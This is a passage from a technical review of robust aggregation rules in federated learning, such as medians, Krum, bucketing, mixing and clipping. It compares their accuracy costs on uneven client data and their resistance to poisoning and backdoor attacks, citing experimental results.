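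$$\text{mean gradient} = p - 0.05, \qquad \text{median gradient} = p$$

Nineteen clients each push the score down slightly and one pushes it up strongly. Averaging takes the strength of each push into account, so it stops changing the bias when $p$ is 5%, the digit's true share of the data. The median ignores strength, so the median gradient is always positive and the score keeps falling until the model almost never predicts the digit.

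An accuracy of 80% understates this loss because the test images had the same imbalance as the training images. The three most common digits made up about 87% of the test images, so a model that recognised those three perfectly and no others would score about 87%. It would score only 30% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the median rules and Krum learned only the two or three most common digits.

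The loss of rare classes may also help edge-case backdoors, which target unusual inputs. A median can suppress updates from the few honest clients that hold correctly labelled examples of those inputs, so less remains to counteract the attackers' false labels.

### Copying an honest client

An attacker can exploit the gap without sending anything abnormal. Karimireddy and colleagues designed an attack called "mimic", in which all the dishonest clients send exact copies of one honest client's gradient. The server cannot tell the copies from the original, so a filter cannot remove them without also removing an honest update. To choose a target, the attackers observe the honest gradients for about one pass over the data, find the direction in which those gradients vary most, and copy a client whose gradient lies far out in that direction.

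Suppose 20 honest clients are split evenly between +1 and −1, and five attackers copy one that holds +1. Then 15 clients send +1 and ten send −1, so the median is +1, while the mean is only 0.2. In general, when a fifth of the clients copy one honest client, the mean moves a fifth of the way from the honest mean to that client's value.

Five of the 25 clients were attackers, the same proportion as before. This time all ten digits were equally common, and each honest client held little more than one of them. Averaging reached 92.73% accuracy, compared with 64.27% for the coordinate-wise median. Training lasted 600 steps instead of 4,500, which probably explains why even averaging scored lower than before. When clients held similar data, the attack had little effect under any rule, because copying a typical gradient does no harm.

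Krum did worst, at 37.33%. A copied gradient has five neighbours at a distance of zero, which gives it an advantage in Krum's scoring. If Krum keeps returning that gradient, the model learns mostly from one client and its one digit.

The accuracy loss depends on the experimental setup. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports an MNIST test in which the geometric median still reached 93.0% accuracy under the copying attack and the trimmed mean reached 93.2%. Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the digits and divided them among clients with almost no overlap, which is close to the worst case for a median.

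### Comparisons from 2026

More recent experiments split the data among clients less extremely, and the median does well in some of them. In *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods with no attackers present, including FedMedian, which takes the coordinate-wise median of the client models. They trained small networks with ten clients for 25 rounds, first with evenly divided data and then with α = 0.5, and averaged three runs.

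On Fashion-MNIST, FedMedian had the highest accuracy of all seven methods in both settings, with 80.9% on even data and 79.2% on uneven data. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 39.3% to 27.1%. FedProx, which averages the client models but discourages each client's model from moving far from the global model, fell from 43.3% to 32.6%. These scores are low for CIFAR-10, so the models were far from fully trained.

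On MNIST with ten clients and uneven data, FedMedian scored 93.0% and averaging scored 95.2%. With 20 clients and 50 rounds, FedMedian scored higher, at 94.8% compared with 93.2% for averaging. Makris and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so these gaps of about two points may be chance. Their version of averaging also weighted clients by dataset size, so some of the difference could come from the weights rather than the median.

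The cost appears to grow with the difficulty of the task. Al-Masri trained models with ten clients at α = 0.3, three of which ran the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Switching from averaging to the median lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 97.3% on MNIST, from 68.1% to 49.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 35.5% to 23.4% on CIFAR-100. Al-Masri calls this difference a "robustness tax". Part of it is damage the attack did to the median, so these figures overstate the cost of the median alone.

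### A blood-cell study with only two clients

The same question matters in medicine, where the rare class may be the one doctors most need to find. In *MorphFed*, Ansah, Ruffell and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise 11 types of white blood cell in images from two institutions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. FedMedian scored highest of four federated methods on both networks they tried, with 57.4% and 58.0%, compared with 56.8% and 55.9% for averaging.

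On one of the networks, however, FedMedian failed completely on metamyelocytes, an immature type of white blood cell, with an F1 score of 0.00. F1 combines the share of these cells that a model finds with how often it is right when it labels a cell as one. FedOpt, which averages the updates and then applies an adaptive step on the server, scored 0.14. Ansah and colleagues conclude that median aggregation suppresses weak signals from the rarest classes.

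That conclusion does not follow from an experiment with two clients. A median limits the influence of outliers only when they are a minority, and two clients cannot be split into a majority and a minority. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so FedMedian was an unweighted average in this experiment.

It may even have been almost identical to the weighted average in the same study. The 11 cell types add up to 9,283 images at one institution and 8,985 at the other. If the clients trained only on these images, the weights in federated averaging would have been 51% and 49%. The small differences in balanced accuracy would then be mostly random variation between runs.

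The metamyelocyte result is also uncertain because the test set contained only 12 of these cells. The two institutions together had just 70 images of them, and even a model trained on the pooled data reached an F1 score of only 0.21. Ansah and colleagues give no scores by cell type for federated averaging, so it may have missed the metamyelocytes too. The older MNIST experiment is better evidence that a median loses rare classes.

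### Taking a median and discarding whole clients

Under a coordinate-wise median, a client loses influence only on the parameters where it differs from the majority, while a discarded client loses all its influence.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) provides the clearest comparison, using medical data split the way it was among real hospitals and regions. Malkani trained simple models 20 times under each rule, with all participants honest. Multi-Krum discarded one participant per round and averaged the other five, while Krum kept only one.

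The table gives average performance, with the figure for the worst-served hospital or region in brackets. The heart figures are accuracy and the skin figures are balanced accuracy. The cancer figures are the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose survival the model ranks in the right order. None of these rules weights participants by dataset size.

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
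|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 70.9% (66.6%) | 82.0% (64.3%) | 49.6% (43.8%) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8% (69.8%) | 79.2% (65.6%) | 44.3% (37.1%) |
| Geometric median | 70.1% (65.8%) | 79.7% (64.4%) | 44.2% (37.8%) |
| Multi-Krum | Needs 5 hospitals | 81.2% (63.8%) | 48.0% (36.8%) |
| Krum | Needs 5 hospitals | 69.0% (51.1%) | 23.2% (17.7%) |

On the cancer and skin data, Multi-Krum, which discards one participant in six, reduced accuracy less on average than the coordinate-wise median. Multi-Krum lost 0.8 and 1.6 points compared with averaging, while the median lost 2.8 and 5.3. Krum, which discards all but one participant, lost 13.0 and 26.4 points.

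On the skin data, Multi-Krum reduced average accuracy only a little, but accuracy at the worst-served centre fell by 7.0 points, slightly more than under the median. Multi-Krum has to discard a client in every round, even when all are honest. Here it kept discarding the same centre, so that centre, which had about a tenth of the images, had no influence.

The median's best result was on the heart data, where it improved on unweighted averaging. The Swiss hospital had the most unusual updates and only 30 training patients. Unweighted averaging gave it a quarter of the influence, and the median roughly halved that. The median's gain probably came from reducing the influence of this small, noisy dataset. Weighting the average by number of patients did this more directly and scored higher, at 74.3%, but the lowest accuracy at any hospital was 63.0%, compared with 69.8% under the median.

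Malkani concludes that the unweighted median rules discount whichever participant's updates differ most from the rest, whatever its size. On the skin data, that participant was the largest centre, which held 53.4% of the training images but had only about 8% of the influence under the median. The smallest centre gained influence, and its own accuracy rose from 76.6% to 91.3% under the geometric median.

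Weighting the median by dataset size also lets a client that holds more than half the data determine the value of every parameter, because a weighted median is the value at which the clients' combined weight reaches one half. The largest of the six skin centres held more than half the data, so the other five had almost no influence on the model. With no attacker involved, the weighted median reached 48.9% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for weighted averaging. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74.3% to 43.1%.

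Malkani also trained models with one hospital missing from every round, which shows the effect of permanently rejecting an honest client. Under unweighted averaging, leaving out the largest skin centre lowered performance for the remaining centres by 10.6 points, and leaving out the Hungarian heart hospital lowered it by 12.8 points for the other three. The excluded hospital could lose much more. Depending on the rule, its accuracy fell by up to 34 points on its own heart patients and up to 42 points on its own skin images.

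Multi-Krum's accuracy loss is only a rough guide to the loss from selecting clients by their distance from a median, because Multi-Krum always rejects a fixed number of clients, whereas a distance cut-off can keep them all when their updates are similar. Al-Masri's FedTether, which reduces weights according to distance from the median, closely matched averaging in the tests at α = 0.3. But it avoids losing accuracy only when every honest client scores below the threshold. In the three-client example, the client with $a=10$ would score about 42 against a threshold of 3, so FedTether would give it practically no weight.

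Discarding updates reduces accuracy more when attackers look typical. In Al-Masri's CIFAR-10 test, Multi-Krum was given the correct number of attackers, three of the ten clients, but still reached only 38.7% accuracy, ten points below the median. If it rejected three honest clients, attackers would make up three of the seven updates it averaged, or 43% instead of 30%. RKD also lost accuracy as client data became more uneven, despite its distillation step.

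Clients that the global model serves badly can also lose out when a server screens updates by size. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a form of federated learning that deliberately enlarges the updates of clients with high losses, so that the model improves for them. Size alone cannot distinguish these updates from ones that an attacker has scaled up. Their method therefore also checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of known classes, and it rejected at most 9.7% of updates from honest high-loss clients. This check needs a small set of correctly labelled examples of every class, which a median does not require.

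## Ways to reduce the accuracy cost

Some remedies average updates before taking the median, add noise, or penalise only extreme clients. These bring the server's result closer to the mean of the honest clients, but they also give an attacker back some influence because the server behaves more like plain averaging. Other remedies change how the clients train. Researchers have tested most of them only against attacks that lower overall accuracy, not against backdoors.

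### Averaging random groups first

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a step called bucketing, which can precede any robust rule. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Shuffle the $K$ client updates at random.
2. Cut the shuffled list into $\lceil K/s\rceil$ groups, or buckets, of at most $s$ clients.
3. Average the updates in each bucket.
4. Take the median of the bucket averages.

With $s=1$ the result is the ordinary median, and with $s=K$ it is the mean. In the earlier example of 21 clients, 11 hold −1 and ten hold +1, so the mean is −0.05 but the median is −1. If the server pairs the clients at random, with one left over, most pairs contain one of each value and average 0, so the median of the 11 bucket averages is 0 in more than 99.9% of shuffles.

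Averaging $s$ honest updates divides their variance by $s$, so the bucket averages are closer together than the individual updates. But one dishonest client corrupts its bucket's average, so if a share $\delta$ of clients is dishonest, the share of bad buckets can be as high as $s\delta$. The table shows this trade-off for 20 clients, two of them dishonest.

| Bucket size | Buckets | Most that can be bad | Chance of that many | Variance of honest averages |
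|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 95% | 1/2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 (40%) | 84% | 1/4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 (50%) | 79% | 1/5 |

With buckets of five, the median fails in about four rounds out of five. Smaller buckets keep an honest majority but still let the attacker shift the median further than it could without buckets. Under the normal model used earlier, if 10% of clients are dishonest, they can shift the plain median by up to 0.14 standard deviations. If each of them lands in a different bucket, the maximum shift rises to 0.23 with buckets of two and 0.48 with buckets of four.

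Bucketing also makes poisoned updates harder for a selection rule to detect. Averaging a bucket of $s$ updates divides a poisoned update's deviation by $s$ but the honest spread only by $\sqrt s$, so with buckets of four the deviation stands out half as much. Dropping a bad bucket also discards its honest clients, so removing two attackers in separate buckets of four would discard six honest clients.

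Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if $s$ is as large as the rule's breakdown point allows, the squared error of the geometric median is at most of order $\delta\rho^2$, which is the best order any method can achieve. Here $\rho^2$ is the expected squared distance between two honest updates. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median is larger by a factor of $d$, the number of parameters, which they suspect comes from measuring the error with Euclidean distance. To choose $s$ this way, the server needs a good estimate of $\delta$.

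They repeated their two MNIST experiments on uneven data, this time with buckets of two. The table gives the new test accuracy and, in brackets, the change from the same rule without bucketing.

| Rule | No attack | Copying attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.7% (0.0) | 92.7% (−0.1) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.6% (+15.2) | 78.6% (+14.3) |
| Geometric median | 97.3% (+14.7) | 91.2% (+12.2) |
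| Krum | 93.3% (+3.4) | 53.2% (+15.8) |

The geometric median came within 1.5 percentage points of averaging's accuracy in both experiments. The coordinate-wise median recovered most of its lost accuracy when there was no attack, but remained 14 points behind under the copying attack. Even a model with 95.6% accuracy may fail to recognize some digits, because the four most common digits made up about 94% of the test images in the experiment without an attack.

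In another test, some workers trained on reversed labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always selected one of these dishonest workers. Each honest worker held a narrow range of digits, while the dishonest ones had the whole dataset, so the dishonest gradients may have looked the most typical. Larger buckets spread Krum's choices more evenly across the workers.

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* showed the limit on dishonest clients when it tested buckets of two with 20 clients on MNIST. The attackers sent enlarged, reversed copies of the honest mean. Rules that tolerated at least six attackers without bucketing failed with more than four when bucketing was applied first. This happens because five attackers all land in different pairs in 52% of shuffles, which makes half of the ten buckets bad.

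Karimireddy and colleagues measured overall accuracy and did not study backdoors. Even a bucket size that fails only occasionally would be risky against a backdoor, because Dao and colleagues were able to plant one under plain averaging with enlarged updates in a single round.

### Averaging each client with its nearest neighbours

Random buckets reduce the variance only on average, and an unlucky shuffle can leave the server worse off than before. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a step without this element of chance, called nearest-neighbour mixing. The server assumes that $f$ clients are dishonest and replaces each update with the average of the $K-f$ updates closest to it, including itself:

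$$y_i = \frac{1}{K-f}\sum_{j\in N(i)} \Delta_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of those updates. The server then applies the median or another robust rule to the mixed updates.

In the five-client example with $f=1$, the four nearest models to each honest client are the four honest ones. Mixing therefore replaces A, B, C and D with the honest mean, (1.025, 2.025), and the poisoned model, E, with (3.08, −0.03). The median of the five mixed models is exactly the honest mean.

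Allouah and colleagues compare rules by a coefficient $\kappa$. A rule's squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. Leaving out constant factors, they found:

$$\kappa_{\text{median}} = \left(1+\frac{f}{K-2f}\right)^2, \qquad \kappa_{\text{best possible}} = \frac{f}{K-2f}$$

With two dishonest clients among 20, these coefficients are 1.27 and 0.125. The median's coefficient is still 1 when $f=0$, so the median can lose accuracy even when every client is honest. Mixing before taking the median reduces the coefficient to the order of $f/K$ for any dishonest minority. The same analysis also removes the factor of $d$ from the bound for the coordinate-wise median.

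Mixing does not preserve the influence of an honest client whose update is far enough from the others. For the values 1, 2 and 10 with $f=1$, mixing produces 1.5, 1.5 and 6. The median is 1.5, so the third client loses its influence, as it did under median-based selection. The server could avoid this by setting $f=0$, but mixing would then replace every update with the plain mean.

Neighbourhood averaging can give a stealthy attacker more influence than plain averaging does. If poisoned updates lie closer to the rest than honest ones do, they enter nearly every neighbourhood average. Two such attackers among 20 clients would supply two of the 18 updates in each average, or 11%, compared with 10% under plain averaging. Dao and colleagues observed poisoned updates like these in edge-case attacks.

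In the MNIST tests that showed the limit of bucketing, mixing worked much better. With half the training data sorted by digit, the robust rules kept high accuracy with nine attackers among 20 clients. With 30% of clients dishonest, mixing helped when up to 60% of the data was sorted, but the rules failed above 80%. At that level of sorting, an honest client's nearest neighbours are more likely to include attackers.

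These results go beyond a guarantee the study cites, that mixing helps when the dishonest share is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$. That threshold is about 9% of clients with the study's exact coefficient for the coordinate-wise median. Like the bucketing experiments, the tests measured accuracy under attack and did not include backdoors.

### Adding noise to the gradients

Chen and colleagues found a way to bring the median closer to the mean without grouping clients. Each gradient receives random noise from a symmetric distribution with a single peak. If $u_i$ are the original values of one parameter, $\bar u$ is their mean, $\xi_i$ is noise with variance 1 and $b$ sets its scale, then for an odd number of clients

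$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{median}(u_i + b\,\xi_i)\bigr] = \bar u + O\!\left(\frac{\max_{i,j}|u_i-u_j|^2}{b}\right), \qquad \operatorname{Var} = O(b^2)$$

The gap between the expected median and the mean therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/b$, while the variance grows as $b^2$. Noise narrows this gap because a client's extreme value no longer always ranks last, and how often it crosses the middle depends on how far away it was.

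For the values 1, 2 and 10, the median is 2 and the mean is 4.33. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value raises the expected median only to 2.2. A standard deviation of 10 raises it to 4.16, but the median in any one round varies by about 7, three times the original gap between the median and the mean. Training has to average out that variation over many rounds or many clients. Chen and colleagues proved that noisy median training can converge to a point where the true average gradient is zero, which ordinary median training cannot guarantee.

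Noise also lets attackers shift the median further, because the maximum shift is proportional to the spread of the values. If the noise is ten times as wide as the spread of the honest values, dishonest clients making up 10% of the total can shift the median by about 1.4 standard deviations of the honest values, compared with 0.14 without noise.

Chen and colleagues studied convergence, not backdoors. Other defences add noise to drown out a backdoor. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) tested this approach on an intrusion detector for oilfield networks, where a trigger made attack traffic look normal. Noise alone left attack success at 99%. Combining noise with limits on the length of each update and of the aggregate lowered attack success to 41%, 15% and 9% at three increasing noise levels, while the F1 score averaged over classes fell from 0.708 to 0.689, 0.680 and 0.615. The trimmed mean held attack success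 to 5.4% without added noise. These results give little reason to expect that noise added to help the median would also stop a backdoor.

### Penalising only clear outliers

FedTether, a method from November 2026, weights clients by their distance from the median update. When no client scores above its threshold, it becomes ordinary federated averaging. Al-Masri tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them dishonest, and α = 0.3. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

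| Rule | "A Little Is Enough" | Reversed updates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Geometric median | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

FedTether scored at or near the top in every column. With four dishonest clients running the subtle "A Little Is Enough" attack, it reached 56.6%, compared with 31.8% for the coordinate-wise median. In a larger test of that attack, with 15 dishonest clients out of 50 and 20 clients picked by the server per round, FedTether scored 60.1%, compared with 61.2% for averaging and 44.4% for the median.

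FedTether probably did well on the subtle attack because it kept most of the attackers' updates. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of averaging, which removes none of them. Keeping the updates is better when the attack does less damage than the defence, but it would be a poor result if they carried a backdoor.

The formula supports this reading, because the server reduces an update's weight only if its squared distance is at least 2.5 times the median. In the earlier example with a million parameters, the easily detected poisoned update has a squared distance only 21% above normal, so FedTether would give it full weight.

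None of these attacks planted a backdoor. Against repeated poisoned updates of ordinary size, FedTether might do little better than averaging.

### Repeating the selection around a moving centre

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues included in their tests, keeps every client but shortens large deviations. The server starts from a guess $v$ and limits how far each update can pull it:

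$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1K\sum_{i}(\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

On uneven MNIST data, this method reached 98.8% accuracy without an attack and 91.5% under the copying attack, nearly matching averaging in both cases without bucketing. Its weakness is that an extreme client still pulls with full strength $\tau$, no matter how far away it is. If several attackers pull in the same direction, they bias the result in every round.

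*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* proves that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics. It proposes a rule from July 2026 that gives distant clients no pull at all. The rule minimises the total of a truncated-quadratic loss over the clients' distances $x$ from the centre:

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/2 & \text{if } x\le\tau\\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } x>\tau\end{cases}$$

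Beyond $\tau$ the loss is flat, so moving the centre slightly towards a distant client gains nothing. In practice, the server moves its estimate towards the clients within $\tau$, checks which clients are now within $\tau$, and repeats this ten times. If the process settles, the result is the average of the kept clients. This makes it a form of median-based selection, because the server sets the cut-off using the coordinate-wise median $m$ and the median absolute deviation of each parameter:

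$$\tau^2 = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\Bigl(\lVert v-m\rVert^2 + \sum_j \text{MAD}_j^2\Bigr)$$

When the estimate equals the median, the cut-off is 3 times the estimated spread if the assumed share of dishonest clients is 10%, but only 1.5 times if it is 30%. In the five-client example with one assumed attacker, $\tau$ starts at 0.45, and the server keeps A to D and gets the honest mean. With the values 1, 2 and 10, it drops the third client and ends at 1.5, so this rule, too, can exclude an honest client whose value is unusual.

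The study tested six attacks meant to lower accuracy, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across them. On MNIST, seven of 20 clients were dishonest and half the data was sorted by class. On CIFAR-10, four of 25 were dishonest and 40% of the data was sorted.

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 57.8–94.4% | 51.2–66.8% |
| Geometric median | 9.5–96.5% | 53.3–72.1% |
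| Huber loss (centred clipping) | 9.8–96.6% | 42.2–71.9% |
| Truncated-quadratic rule | 91.5–96.8% | 68.2–71.8% |

The truncated-quadratic rule was by far the most consistent. It also stayed about as accurate when the server did not know the number of attackers and assumed that nearly half the clients were dishonest.

The rule's lowest score on MNIST came under the subtle "A Little Is Enough" attack. Against that attack, the coordinate-wise median scored slightly higher (91.9%) and the Huber loss higher still (94.3%). Updates just inside the cut-off enter the average at full weight, and a stealthy backdoor would get in the same way. None of the six attacks planted a backdoor, so the rule's effect on backdoor attack success remains unknown.

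### Making honest updates more alike

Local training can also reduce disagreement between clients before the server filters their updates. FedDAB, from *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, adds a term to each client's training loss. For every image, the term pulls the client model's internal representation towards the global model's and pushes it away from that of the client's previous model. The server then checks the updates' direction and signs, and drops those whose scores are more than one standard deviation from the median.

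Unlike the remedies so far, FedDAB was designed for and tested against backdoors. The tests covered a fixed trigger, a distributed trigger and two attacks that constrain the poisoned updates to make them harder to detect. Each test used 20 clients, with 30%, 40% or 50% of them dishonest. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack success rate against FedDAB stayed below 5% in all 12 combinations of attack and share of dishonest clients. For the fixed trigger with half the clients dishonest, it was 4.2%, compared with 10.5% for Multi-Krum, 45.6% for the geometric median and 98.3% for averaging.

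Those results go beyond what the method's proof covers, since the proof requires fewer than a third of the clients to be dishonest. They also come from data spread fairly evenly across clients (α = 1.0). Because the tests used the complete method, they do not separate the effect of the changed training from that of the filter. Dishonest clients can ignore the extra term, which may help the server because only the honest updates then move closer together. However, an attacker who uses the term could move their update closer to the honest ones too.

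### Keeping part of each model personal

Sharing only part of the model avoids some of the disagreement between clients. In the turbofan study, Mitra and colleagues let each client keep its own final layers, called a head, and share only the earlier layers, which turn sensor readings into features. Clients whose engines fail in different ways can then learn different heads without affecting the shared layers.

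With honest clients, personal heads closed about 70% of the gap in prediction error between clients training alone and one model trained on all the data. FedProx closed 21%, changing the clients' weights in the average closed 10%, and federated averaging closed none. The benefit of personal heads was smaller on the harder data, where they reduced the error from 20.3 to 19.6 cycles. Each client's engines in that data flew under six different conditions, and a separate head for each client does not remove that variation within a client.

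Personal heads alone gave no protection against the backdoor, because the poison works through the shared layers. Mitra and colleagues therefore applied Krum to the shared layers and kept the heads local. The table compares attack success under this combination and under Krum alone.

| Setting | Krum alone | Personal heads and Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Four clients | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Six clients | 3.4% | 4.2% |
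| Four clients, harder data | 16.1% | 14.7% |

The differences are small and vary in direction, and the 6.4% for Krum alone had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs. Krum therefore seems to provide nearly all the protection, while the personal heads recover some of the accuracy lost by using Krum. Mitra and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy loss as small.

They did not combine personal heads with a median, which would offer little protection with only four clients. Personal heads also give each client a different model. This suits airlines with their own fleets, but not a server that must supply one model to users who have no data.
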